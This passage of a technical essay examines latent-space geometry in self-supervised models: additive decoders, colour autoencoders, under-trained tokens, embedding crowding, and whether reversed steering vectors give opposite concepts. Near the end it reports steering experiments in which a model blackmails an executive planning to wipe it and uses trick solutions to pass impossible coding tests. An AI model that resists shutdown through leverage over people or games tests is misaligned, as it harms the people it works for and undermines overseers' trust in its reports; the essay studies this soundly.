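with weights that add up to one, one of them negative. If the images were additive in the same way, the three known classes would determine the fourth. But they are not. Adding the pixels of a large blue circle and a small red one and subtracting those of a large red one gives blue in the middle, surrounded by a ring of the wrong colour. The network must have combined colour and size in some other way, which the three classes alone didn't dictate.

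Some scenes are additive. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, studied decoders of the form

$$f(z) = \sum_B f^{(B)}(z_B)$$

where each block $B$ of the code produces its own image and the decoder adds the images together. Take two balls that move up and down, and suppose the training images never show both in the upper half. The missing image equals the one with only the first ball high, plus the one with only the second ball high, minus the one with both low.

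They proved that an additive decoder that reconstructs its training images perfectly must get such missing combinations right. The proof assumes that the process that generates the images is also additive, that each object's image changes in a sufficiently nonlinear way as the object moves, and that the region of training codes is connected. If the images depended linearly on the code, the autoencoder could mix the two balls' positions in its code and undo the mixing in the decoder. If the region were split into separate pieces, a block of the code could stand for one ball in one piece and for the other ball in another.

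Across 10 random initializations, additive decoders scored 89.5 out of 100 for matching the true heights on the unseen combinations, compared with 73.7 for ordinary decoders. Both kinds reconstructed the training images well. But an additive decoder can't represent one ball hiding another, so the theorem doesn't cover most photographs.

Lachapelle and colleagues stress that separating the properties in the code isn't enough. Unless something restricts the kind of function they compute, two decoders can produce the same output for every training image, use equally well-separated codes and still produce different outputs elsewhere. The guarantee in Lachapelle's theorem covers only new combinations of familiar values. It doesn't extend past the end of a scale, where Schott's encoders usually failed, so it doesn't cover a ball higher than any in training. It also allows a code to run from high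 to low instead of from low to high, so it doesn't fix the meaning of a code's sign.

### Why the colours formed a circle

The web post *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* describes a small autoencoder that seems to develop opposites without instructions. It compresses a colour's red, green and blue values into four numbers, then reconstructs the colour from them. Only red had an assigned position. After training, the other vivid hues formed an evenly spaced circle, like a colour wheel.

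Four penalties imposed much of this structure. An anchor penalty pulled red towards a chosen point, a plane penalty pushed the last two of the four numbers towards zero for vivid colours, a unit-length penalty pushed every code towards length 1, and a repulsion penalty pushed codes apart. The post acknowledges that vivid colours were tied to the plane. The points of length 1 in that plane form a circle, so vivid colours that satisfied both the plane and unit-length penalties had to lie on it.

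The order of the hues came from the data. Vivid colours form a closed loop along six edges of the cube of possible colours, from red through yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta back to red. A continuous encoder that gives each hue its own place on a circle has to preserve this order.

| Feature of the circle | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| Vivid hues lie in one plane | Plane penalty |
| The loop is round | Plane and unit-length penalties together |
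| Hues are evenly spaced | Repulsion penalty |
| Red is at a known point | Anchor |
| Yellow lies between red and green | Colour data |
| Cyan is opposite red | Order of the hues, with even spacing |
| Hues run clockwise or anticlockwise | Random initialization, since the loss is the same either way |

Cyan is also the opposite of red before any training. Reflecting pure red, (1, 0, 0), through middle grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), gives cyan, (0, 1, 1). Early in training, the codes briefly resembled the colour cube, then became a sphere when the unit-length penalty grew stronger. So the network preserved an opposition already in the data, as StyleGAN may have done with faces.

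Autoencoders can learn meaningful quantities without such penalties. In *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders*, Weinmann and Klopotek (2026) trained networks to reconstruct simulated magnets, which are grids of 256 spins that point up or down. The networks learned magnetization first and energy later, although the loss compared only individual spins. Deep networks with moderate or high learning rates stalled before learning either. Flipping every spin reverses the magnetization without changing the energy. The simulated data contain both the original and the flipped grids, so here too the reversed magnetization lies in an occupied region.

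In follow-up work on the colours, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, put red at (1, 0, 0, 0) and then deleted the first coordinate from the network. The squared error rose by 0.33 for red and 0.34 for cyan, but didn't change for lime or purple. Cyan evidently sat opposite red on the same axis, and deleting that axis left the network unable to reconstruct either colour.

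The errors also show what the decoder produces from an unfamiliar code. After the deletion, the network rescales what remains of red's code to length 1. A random colour would give an average error of 1/3, close to the observed 0.33. In a second intervention, Fraser and Wielopolski removed red's component from the code without restoring the length, which moved red to the centre of the sphere, where no colour's code lies. The decoder then output dark grey, with an error of 0.28. Middle grey, the average of all colours, is the best constant guess and would give an error of 0.25, so the decoder came fairly close.

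The author's notebooks record attempts to delete red and keep cyan. *Experiment 2.9* explains that a penalty kept all colours away from the point opposite red, as intended, but deleting red's axis then removed much more than red. Fraser and Wielopolski solved this by adding a fifth number to the latent code, more layers, and penalties that reserved one axis for red. Deleting that axis raised the error for red by 0.34 and left the error for cyan unchanged. This result comes from the most selective of the best models among 60 training runs, and selectivity varied considerably between runs.

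The network therefore did not have to place cyan opposite red on the anchored axis, even though the two colours are opposites in the data. The redesigned network would also allow a cleaner test of what the decoder produces opposite red, because training kept colours away from the negative end of red's axis. If the decoder produced cyan there, it would have continued the scale into an empty region. Grey would suggest that the output returns to the average, and colours that varied with the seed would suggest that the output depends on the initialization.

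### Prompts with negative weights

Image generators that take written prompts offer an informal version of the same test. At each step, a diffusion model predicts the noise in the current image $x$, once with the prompt $c$ and once without it. A common method called classifier-free guidance combines the two predictions:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x) + s\,\big[\epsilon(x,c)-\epsilon(x)\big]$$

At $s = 1$ the model follows the prompt, and larger values make the image match it more closely. At $s = -1$ the result is $2\epsilon(x)-\epsilon(x,c)$, the reflection of the prompted prediction through the unprompted one. This is the anti-face formula applied to predicted noise. Many programs implement negative prompts differently, by replacing $\epsilon(x)$ with the prediction for an unwanted prompt.

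Guidance favours images roughly in proportion to $p(x)\,p(c|x)^s$, where $p(c|x)$ is the probability that the prompt $c$ describes the image $x$. A negative $s$ therefore favours images that the prompt describes badly. A person's name describes almost every picture badly, so using one as the prompt favours images that are "not this person", much as a low score for the class "cat" means "not a cat".

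The best-known example is an anecdote from 2022. An artist who goes by Supercomposite reported that giving the prompt "Brando" a negative weight produced a logo with a skyline and garbled lettering. Giving that lettering a negative weight then produced several images of the same distressed-looking woman, whom the artist named Loab, rather than Marlon Brando. Similarly, in Badger's results with dog breeds, reversing twice rarely led back to the first breed.

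The images became famous because they were disturbing, and nobody knows how many other negated prompts gave dull results. A proper test would negate many ordinary prompts and many meaningless ones, with several random seeds for each. People who didn't know which prompt produced which image would then try to match each image to the prompt it was supposed to reverse.

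## Which parts of a self-supervised model's space stay empty, and what lies there?

The empty regions of an image generator's latent space have no sharp edges. A language model's occupied points are easier to list, because the model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens (words and pieces of words) and one output vector for each. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, has 50,257 tokens. It works like a classifier with one class per token. It gives token $i$ the score $w_i\cdot g(x)$, where $w_i$ is the token's output vector and $g(x)$ is the feature vector of the text $x$. In training, the correct class is the token that comes next in the text.

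A language model's vocabulary can contain tokens that never occur as the next token in its training text, because developers usually build the vocabulary with a separate algorithm, often from different text.

### Why unused tokens drift together

By the earlier gradient formula for a softmax head, one training step on a text $x$ changes the vector of token $i$ by $-\eta\,(p_i-y_i)\,g(x)$. An unused token $u$ is never the target, so $y_u$ is always 0. After training on the texts $x_1, \dots, x_T$, its vector is

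$$w_u(T) = w_u(0) - \eta\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_u(x_t)\,g(x_t)$$

Each training step pushes the vector away from the current features, in proportion to the probability the model gives the token. The formula doesn't include the token's spelling or meaning.

Suppose the vectors for two unused tokens start at (0.1, 0.2) and (−0.2, 0.1), which are perpendicular. The features alternate between (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and training subtracts a total of one copy of each from both vectors. This moves both by (−2, 0), to (−1.9, 0.2) and (−2.2, 0.1), which have a cosine of 0.998. Training has given them nearly the same direction, but the difference between them is still (0.3, 0.1), which comes entirely from the initialization.

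The drift depends on the features sharing a component. If they pointed equally often in opposite directions, the pushes would largely cancel. The drift also slows as the token's probability falls.

It would be slow from the start under plain gradient descent, because a token's initial probability is only about 1 in 50,000. Adam makes it faster. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the average squared gradient of a token's vector is roughly proportional to how often the token occurs, so Adam's rescaling gives rare tokens much larger steps than their gradients alone would.

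An unused token is included in the softmax, unlike a classifier's spare output. The loss therefore constrains the token's score, but only by pushing it down.

### Finding tokens that training never used

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used the shared direction to find such tokens. They averaged the output vectors of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, and measured how closely every other token's vector aligned with that average. In OLMo v1.7, an open model for which they could obtain token counts, this alignment tracked how often a token occurred in the training data, for common tokens as well as rare ones.

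Land and Bartolo suggest, as a working hypothesis, that the model learns a constant component in its features that gives all these tokens very negative scores. If so, the shared direction has a meaning, but only that these tokens are never the next token.

Many models use a separate set of vectors to read tokens, and these input vectors behave differently because each gets a gradient only when its token occurs in the text. If weight decay applies to every vector, as in OLMo v1.7, the input vectors of unused tokens shrink almost to zero. GPT-NeoX and Pythia apply weight decay only to vectors in use, and the first version of OLMo didn't apply it to input vectors at all, so in these models the input vectors of unused tokens keep their random initial values.

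For models with separate input vectors, Land and Bartolo mainly used the length of a token's input vector to identify tokens that might be under-trained. They then tested the most suspicious 2 percent by prompting the model to repeat each one. They counted a token as under-trained if the model always gave it a probability below 1 percent. In OLMo, testing this 2 percent found 175 under-trained tokens, while testing nearly the whole vocabulary found 191.

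| Model | Source of the vocabulary | Under-trained tokens among those tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | The model's own training data | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 of 993 |
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | OpenAI's vocabulary, with many additions | 2,450 of 2,966 |

Under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1 percent of a model's vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-J share a vocabulary, but the token " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed the test in GPT-J and was not among the failures in GPT-2, so its behaviour depends on the training text and not on the string itself. Land and Bartolo traced several long under-trained tokens in the code model StarCoder2 to a single document that illustrated the maximum length of variable names in Java.

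Some models, including GPT-2 and Gemma, use the same vectors for input and output. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found that the output role shapes these shared vectors more than the input role does. They compared a version of OLMo-1B that has shared vectors with one that has separate vectors. After the best linear alignment, the shared vectors had an average cosine of 0.72 with the separate output vectors and 0.53 with the separate input vectors. The two versions were trained on different editions of the data, which could also affect this comparison, but increasing the input gradients during training reduced the imbalance. This supports the explanation that stronger output gradients cause it. In a model with shared vectors, an unused token's input vector is therefore also the one that output training has pushed away.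 Many recent large models, such as Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, keep the two sets separate.

### The narrow cone

Crowding can also affect tokens that training uses all the time. *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling* (Mimno and Thompson, 2017) studied an older method that gives each word two vectors, one for the word itself and one for its role as context. Training raises the dot product for pairs of words that occur together and lowers it for random pairs. The word vectors ended up in a narrow cone, pointing away from the context vectors. The cone's width depended on the ratio of real to random pairs, and related methods didn't necessarily produce a cone. When most pairs are random, pointing the word vectors away from the context vectors is an easy way to make most dot products negative, whatever the words mean.

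In 2019, Gao and colleagues described similar crowding in language models and called it the representation degeneration problem. Researchers first took it to mean that the vectors filled only a thin cone. As *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* recounts, Biś and colleagues showed in 2021 that the vectors spread almost evenly around their own average, and that the average had moved away from the origin. Suppose each token's vector is a random vector of length 1 plus a common vector of length $c$. In a high-dimensional space, the cosine between two tokens is then about

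$$\frac{c^2}{1+c^2}$$

which is 0 without a shift and 0.8 for a shift of length 2. The cone disappears if we measure from the average.

Adam shifts the summed weights of a softmax head without changing any probability. This shift differs from the drift of unused tokens, which move relative to the other tokens and become less probable. Plain gradient descent produces only the drift.

The shift nearly destroyed the match with human judgements of word similarity in the earlier result, but it did less damage in the larger models that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained. At 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters, the correlation with those judgements was 0.52 to 0.55 under ordinary Adam and 0.66 to 0.67 under the modified version. These models also used a newer architecture and different text, so size may not be the only reason for the smaller gap.

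The size of the shift varies widely between current models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared six of them and found that crowding in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was about 60 times as strong as in the next most crowded model. It also cites Mu and Viswanath's 2018 finding that the few directions common to all word vectors reflect word frequency more than meaning, and that removing them improves performance on other tasks.

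The shift can also make all the scores large, which makes rounding errors more likely on a computer with limited precision. *Output Embedding Centering* gives the example of one token with a score of 128.5 and ten with scores of 128. The first token should get a probability of 0.142, but if the computer rounds 128.5 to 128, it gets 0.091. Subtracting the average vector after every training step removes the shift. In models with up to 221 million parameters, this kept training stable at learning rates where ordinary training diverged, so a direction that the loss leaves free can still affect whether training succeeds.

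### Objectives that spread points apart

Contrastive learning puts direct pressure on how a model uses its space. In SimCLR, a standard method for images, the experimenters make two altered views of each photograph, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. The network turns the views of photograph $i$ into codes $z_i$ and $z_i'$. With $B$ photographs in a batch, the loss is

$$L = \frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[-\frac{\text{sim}(z_i,z_i')}{\tau} + \log\sum_{j\neq i}\exp\left(\frac{\text{sim}(z_i,z_j')}{\tau}\right)\right]$$

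where sim is the cosine and $\tau$ is a constant. The first part pulls matching views together, and the second pushes views of different photographs apart.

The loss is higher when different photographs have similar codes. With four photographs, $\tau = 0.5$, and identical codes for each pair of matching views, the loss is $-2+\log(3e^2)\approx 1.10$ if all four photographs share a single code, because every cosine is 1. It falls to about −1.57 if their codes point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, where the cosine between different photographs is −1/3.

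A shift common to all the codes also increases the loss. Cosines can't exceed 1, so once matching views coincide, the shift can only make views that don't match more similar. Photographs also differ from unused tokens, which are only ever pushed away, because every photograph has a matching partner.

The results in language are mixed. *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) reports that contrastive training spread a language model's token representations more evenly. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) compared versions of Llama and found that unsupervised contrastive training lowered the average similarity between words the most, while supervised contrastive training left it highest. Even unsupervised training made little difference to the similarity between words in the same sentence. This would make sense if the loss compared whole sentences, since it would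 then not directly push apart the words within a sentence.

Models that represent sentences as vectors can also crowd those vectors together. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) treated single tokens as whole sentences and found that their vectors had an average similarity of 0.79 in gte-small and 0.51 in jina-embeddings-v3. Single tokens rarely appear as sentences in training, so a model can spread out its training sentences and still crowd the single tokens together.

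### Clusters without labels

A loss that separates photographs doesn't specify which of them should be neighbours. *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning* (Ben-Shaul, Galanti and colleagues, 2023) examined the resulting arrangement in networks trained without labels on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Most of the experiments used VICReg, which also pulls matching views together. Instead of pushing different photographs apart, VICReg uses a regularization term that keeps each number in the code varying across the batch and discourages different numbers from varying together.

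To measure clustering, they assigned each photograph to the category whose average features were closest. This was correct for about 41 percent of the training photographs, compared with 1 percent for guessing. When they treated each photograph as its own category, with its altered views as members, accuracy was close to 100 percent. The loss explicitly encourages views of the same photograph to cluster, but not photographs of the same category.

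The timing suggests that regularization drives the semantic clustering, as Ben-Shaul and colleagues conclude. Views of the same photograph clustered early in training, and the loss term that pulls them together hardly improved after that. The regularization term kept falling, and a linear probe kept getting better at identifying the categories.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the two parts acted together throughout. Random codes could satisfy the regularization term by varying widely and independently, without grouping cats with cats. The term may produce meaning only while the other part forces the network to ignore cropping and colour changes, since the features that survive such changes often concern the object in the photograph. Training with different alterations, or reducing the pull after the early phase, would test this. Ben-Shaul and colleagues say it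 is still unclear why the clusters follow semantic categories.

As a baseline, they trained a separate classifier and saved the labels it gave at different stages, from random weights to the end of training. Labels from the random network depend on the pixels, so photographs with similar pixels should often get the same label. During self-supervised training, probes for labels close to the true categories improved greatly, while probes for the random network's labels hardly improved. Pixel similarity alone therefore doesn't explain the result.

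The comparison with supervised training depends on whether the photographs are new. On the training set, a supervised network placed every photograph closest to its own category's average. On new photographs, the self-supervised network did slightly better than a supervised one trained without altered views, but training with altered views also improved the supervised network significantly.

Compared with randomly labeled groups, the true categories separated mainly because their averages moved apart, while the relative spread within them stayed fairly constant. Spreading points out can therefore widen the gaps between categories. But the loss compares only the codes of actual photographs, so it doesn't give the gaps any meaning.

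### Asking GPT-J to define an empty point

In *Mapping the semantic void*, Matthew Watkins (posting as mwatkins, 2023) tested how a language model responds to vectors in such gaps. He replaced a token's input vector with a vector that belongs to no token, then had GPT-J complete the prompt "A typical definition of … is". He sampled 100 random points at each of 112 distances from the centroid, the average of all the token vectors.

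The distances in the occupied region are consistent with a random cloud of tokens around a centroid. The centroid is 1.72 from the origin, and most tokens lie about 1 from the centroid. Tokens scattered at random at that distance would be about $\sqrt{1.72^2+1^2}\approx 1.99$ from the origin and $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ from each other. Watkins measured about 2 and 1.42. He first described the region as the intersection of two shells, but commenters pointed out that any random cloud in a high-dimensional space looks like a shell from every reference point.

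The definitions changed with distance:

| Distance from the centroid | Cosine with the centroid | Common definitions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | A person who is not a member of a group |
| 1 | 0.86 | Members of groups, people with power, states of being |
| 5 | 0.32 | More varied, including small, round, flat or sharp things |
| 500 and beyond | Below 0.004 | A member of a group with some common characteristic |

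The cosines follow from the centroid's length if the random step is perpendicular to it, which is nearly true in 4,096 dimensions. They matter because GPT-J uses layer normalization, which makes a vector's direction more important than its length. Points sampled near the centroid are almost the same input, so we should expect similar answers. Beyond a distance of 500, moving further hardly changes the direction, so the mixture of answers should stabilize.

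Normalization could also explain why points only 0.05 from the origin already gave varied definitions. Rescaling turns these short vectors into full-sized ones with unrelated directions.

This explains why the answers change with distance, but not why so many are about belonging to a group. Watkins later gave GPT-J the same kind of prompt with nothing between the quotation marks, and it answered "A person who is a member of a group." He took this as evidence against the normalization explanation. But the result is compatible with that explanation, because normalization can determine which points the model treats as similar, while the model has a default reply for a word it can't identify.

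The results at large distances also suggest that the definitions are a default reply. Two random points at distance 500 lie in almost perpendicular directions, yet their definitions tend to be alike. If the definitions described the regions, nearly every direction in the space would have to mean "a member of a group".

Under-trained tokens produced similar answers without any artificial vector. GPT-3 defined " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "a person who is not a member of the dominant culture". Watkins reports a consensus that the vectors of such tokens had barely moved from their random starting values. But several of them are among the tokens closest to the centroid in GPT-J, and if they had barely moved from a random start around the origin, they would be at least about 1.7 from the centroid. They would lie near it if every input vector had a shared part and a token-specific part, and the token-specific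 part stayed small for unused tokens.

The sequel *What’s up with all the non-Mormons?* extended the experiment to fifteen other models from four families and got many of the same oddly specific definitions. Models start from different random weights, so a random point in one has no counterpart in another. The shared definitions therefore seem to come from something the models have in common, such as the dictionary style of the prompt and similar training text.

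Changing the prompt had the greatest effect near the centroid. When Watkins began the prompt with "According to the dictionary", about 90 percent of the definitions at distance 0.1 became "'to be' or 'to become'". If that region represented people outside a group, changing the prompt shouldn't turn its definition into a verb. At a distance of 1.5, however, some very specific definitions returned almost word for word. This could mean that the points themselves affect the definitions there, but both prompts ask for a dictionary entry, so they may produce the same stock replies.

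The varied definitions at intermediate distances are the best candidates for real information about empty points. They were richest at distances of 5 to 10, well outside the cloud of tokens. One commenter guessed that vectors there resemble the model's representations of phrases that take several tokens, such as "spotted salamander". The published counts aren't enough to tell whether this is right, because they don't show whether a given point has a consistent meaning, and Watkins chose the keywords for each theme after reading the definitions.

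A better test would ask the model several unrelated questions about each point, such as what it is made of, where one might find it and whether it is alive. Judges would then read one set of answers and choose which of two others came from the same point, with all the points at the same distance, so guessing would succeed half the time. Asking the same questions about an empty string and invented words would show how often the model gives a default reply, and asking them about ordinary tokens would show how well the judges do when there is a meaning to find. If the judges could match answers at distance 5 but not at 500, the model would be responding to the particular point at 5 and giving a default reply at 500.

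## Does reversing a direction in a self-supervised model give the opposite concept?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from the internal activations of language models, not their outputs. Researchers can treat the layers up to some point as an encoder and the activations there as its output, which encodes the text so far. The training loss sets a target for the next word but not for these activations, so it doesn't directly determine what any direction in them, or its reverse, represents.

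### Why hot and cold lie close together

Older methods such as word2vec train word vectors to predict which words occur near each other. Both "hot" and "cold" occur near "water", "weather" and "drink", so their vectors end up similar. *Effect of Text Color on Word Embeddings* (2020) compared synonym and antonym pairs from WordNet and found that the word2vec similarity between the two words in a pair covered about the same range for both groups. According to *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), later studies report the same problem in the vectors of transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

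*Solving Verbal Comprehension Questions in IQ Test by Knowledge-Powered Word Embedding* (2015) used the closeness of antonyms' vectors to answer antonym questions. One solver picked the candidate word nearest to the given word. A second solver compared the difference between the two words' vectors with a learned vector for the antonym relation, and it did better.

A small example shows why reversing a word's vector can fail to give its antonym. Suppose the first coordinate measures how closely a word relates to temperature, and the second whether the temperature is high or low. "Hot" is at (3, 1) and "cold" at (3, −1), so their cosine is 0.8. The reverse of "hot" is (−3, −1), which has a cosine of −0.8 with "cold" but 0.84 with an unrelated word such as "treaty", at (−2, 0.5). As with reversed class vectors, the best match is the word least similar to the original, which is seldom the antonym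 if the antonym is one of the original's close neighbours. If all the word vectors lie in a narrow cone, the reversed vector points to a region with no words.

Reversing the difference between two words works much better. "Hot" minus "cold" is (0, 2), and subtracting this from "hot" gives "cold". The temperature coordinate stays at 3, so the result is still about temperature.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, studied such differences in the word vectors of language models. They used pairs such as "kind" and "cruel" to define directions, and the positions of other words along these directions correlated highly with human ratings. But shifting a word along one direction also moved it along others, in proportion to the cosine between the directions. If the direction from "kind" to "cruel" has a cosine of 0.5 with the direction from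 "soft" to "hard", a step towards cruelty is also half a step towards hardness.

Word vectors contain some information about which words are opposites. *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings* (2020) trained classifiers to tell antonyms from synonyms using the vectors of both words. FastText vectors worked best and GloVe vectors worst. The same study trained a network on known pairs to map the vectors into a new space, where antonyms tended to lie further apart. *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (2016) added information about contrasting words to the vectors' training, which also made antonyms easier to tell from synonyms. Both methods used extra supervision to get a separation that training to predict nearby words doesn't provide.

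### Two-sided and one-sided directions

To find a steering vector, researchers usually run a language model on two sets of texts, A and B, and subtract the average activations, $v = \bar h_A - \bar h_B$. They then add $\alpha v$ to an activation $h$ while the model generates text. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the activation towards A, and a negative one pushes it towards B. If the texts in B express the opposite of A, the direction is two-sided, and its reverse points towards activations that real text produces. If B is ordinary text, the direction is one-sided, and the opposite concept had no part in defining it.

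Suppose an activation has one coordinate for mood and another for emotional intensity. Neutral text averages (0, 0), happy text (2, 1) and sad text (−2, 1). Half the difference between happy and sad is (2, 0), and the difference between happy and neutral is (2, 1).

| Direction | Added to neutral text | Subtracted from neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided, (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| One-sided, (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (−2, −1) |

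Both reversals lower the mood. The one-sided reversal also lowers the intensity below that of neutral text, because the vector includes the intensity that happy and sad text share, and reversing the vector flips that too. If no real text has negative intensity, the later layers never received such a code in training, so training didn't constrain what they do with it. The Golden Gate Bridge direction has no mood coordinate, so reversing it can only push the bridge feature below its level in text that has nothing to do with the bridge.

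In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a two-sided direction can be found from one side alone. They ran 100 pairs of positive and negative sentences through three models and took the ten strongest directions in the activations. In the two Gemma models, the ten directions from all the sentences captured at least 95 percent of the squared length of the positive-minus-negative vector, while the ten from the positive or negative sentences alone captured about 10 percent. The gap was smaller in a Qwen model and for political leaning. Some advantage for the pooled sentences is unavoidable, because the difference between the two averages is itself a weighted sum of the pooled activations. Still, in the Gemma models, positive sentences alone revealed very little of the direction that leads to negative ones.

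### Why opposite effects are weak evidence

Let $s(h)$ be any score of the model's output, such as how positive the text is. For a small step,

$$s(h+\alpha v) \approx s(h) + \alpha\,\nabla s(h)\cdot v$$

Reversing a small step along $v$ reverses the change in the score, as it would for any direction, including a random one. This is another reason the opposite test needs random directions for comparison. It also matters whether the text still makes sense after a larger step.

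*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that some steering vectors slightly improved Gemma-2-2B-it's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Reversing the vectors' sign eliminated these gains or turned them into losses. The paper takes this to suggest that the steered concept interacts with the tested ability and that the gains aren't a generic effect of weak perturbations. But a random vector should also help slightly with one sign and hurt with the other, so supporting that conclusion requires a comparison with random vectors.

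Unequal effects are also hard to interpret, because many scores have a ceiling. Suppose a model gives cheerful answers with probability 0.9, a logit of about 2.2. Raising the logit by 2 gives a probability of 0.985, and lowering it by 2 gives 0.55. The same size change in logit therefore raises the probability by 8.5 percentage points or lowers it by 35. The choice of scale matters for side effects too. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) steered along 32 antonym axes and found that the side effects on other axes clustered around zero when measured in probabilities, but not in logits.

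### Emotions with both signs

*Negative Before Positive* (2026) took a direction from good-news texts in three small models and applied it to 50 neutral prompts with both signs at equal strength:

| Model | More positive when added | More negative when subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 100% | 82% |
| Qwen-3B | 92% | 84% |

The reversal worked on most prompts in all three models, though less reliably than the original direction. Small steps in random directions should, on average, move about half the prompts each way, so even 70 percent is probably above that baseline. The score rises steadily with steering strength, which the paper uses to argue that the direction isn't noise, but a random direction could also produce a steady rise.

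Other work on valence, the scale from unpleasant to pleasant, does include random directions. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) steered along 12 angles in a plane defined by valence and emotional intensity. Steering in opposite directions along valence had symmetric effects on the tone of the answers, and random directions had no systematic effect. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) built its direction from 56 passages for each of four pleasant and four unpleasant states, applied both signs at equal length, and used random directions as controls in some experiments. The data in both papers include both ends of the valence scale, so these experiments test two-sided directions.

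Rating only the mood of steered text can miss that the text is incoherent. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters scored text from a model steered towards joy or towards anger. On a ten-point scale, valence averaged 7.29 for joy and 1.08 for anger, while coherence averaged 8.45 for joy and only 2.43 for anger. The angry text was extremely profane and barely readable, so steering towards anger was less usable than steering towards joy.

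The most detailed results come from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. Each emotion's vector is the model's average activation on that emotion's stories minus the average over all the emotions. The 171 vectors therefore add up to zero, like the class vectors in an ideal classifier, so the reverse of "happy" depends on which other emotions are on the list.

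Sofroniew and colleagues also calculated which tokens each vector directly makes more or less likely. This calculation is linear, so the tokens that a vector lowers are the ones its reverse raises:

| Emotion | Raised by the vector | Raised by its reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | desperate, urgent, bankrupt | pleased, amusing, enjoying |
| Sad | grief, tears, lonely | excited, excitement |
| Happy | excited, excitement, exciting | silence, anger, angry |
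| Loving | treasure, loved, loving | supposedly, presumably, allegedly |
| Surprised | shock, stun | dignity, tonight, glad |

A vector can have a clear meaning in one direction without a clear opposite in the other. The reverse of the "sad" vector favours excitement, but the reverse of "happy" favours anger more than sadness. The reverse of "loving" favours words of doubt, and the reverse of "surprised" shows no obvious opposite.

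They then steered the model in two tests of behaviour. In one, the model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to wipe it is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In the other, it gets impossible programming tasks, which it can pass only with a trick that defeats their purpose.

| Behaviour | Vector | Subtracted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Desperate | 0% | 72% |
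| Blackmail | Calm | 66% | 0% |
| Trick solutions | Desperate | about 5% | about 70% |
| Trick solutions | Calm | about 65% | about 10% |

By these rates, subtracting "calm" has nearly the same effect as adding "desperate", but the transcripts were less alike. In a programming example, adding "desperate" left no visible emotion in the text, while subtracting "calm" produced capital letters and interrupted sentences. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, which is unexpected if the opposite of nervousness is calm. The model then wrote confidently and expressed few moral reservations. Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail, so two emotions with opposite valence can have the same effect on a behaviour. These comparisons are between emotion vectors. Testing a random vector of the same length would show how easily the blackmail rate changes in general.

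Steering also matters because decoding is weak evidence here. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the story method with averaged word vectors, which don't capture word order or context. These also identified the emotions, even when the stories avoided the emotion words. According to the paper, this baseline can't explain the steering results.

### Personas and their far ends

Anthropic's persona vectors, from 2025, apply the same subtraction to character traits. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a description of a trait, and a negative coefficient suppresses the trait. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, used the method on ten traits that form five opposed pairs. For each trait, one set of system prompts asked the model to show it and another asked it to suppress it. Another language model then scored the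 trait in the steered answers from 0 to 100:

| Trait | Coefficient −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Much of the asymmetry comes from the model's default behavior. Its responses are already calm, so adding the calm vector can hardly make them calmer, but subtracting it can make them much less calm. The "self-interested" trait barely increases even when its vector is applied at double strength, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training.

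A dull or evasive answer would score low for "outgoing", so a low score doesn't show that the model has become solitary. Two other results test more directly whether reversing a vector gives the opposite trait. Feng and colleagues extracted the vectors for opposed traits separately, yet the cosines between them were strongly negative. Adding "outgoing" while subtracting "solitary" also raised extraversion more than adding "outgoing" alone, so subtracting the solitary vector had part of the same effect as adding the outgoing one.

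However, two directions can have a negative cosine without representing opposite concepts. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports a cosine of −0.55 between the directions for agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists treat these as separate dimensions of personality, and a disagreeable person need not be anxious. Reversing the agreeableness direction would still move the model partly towards neuroticism.

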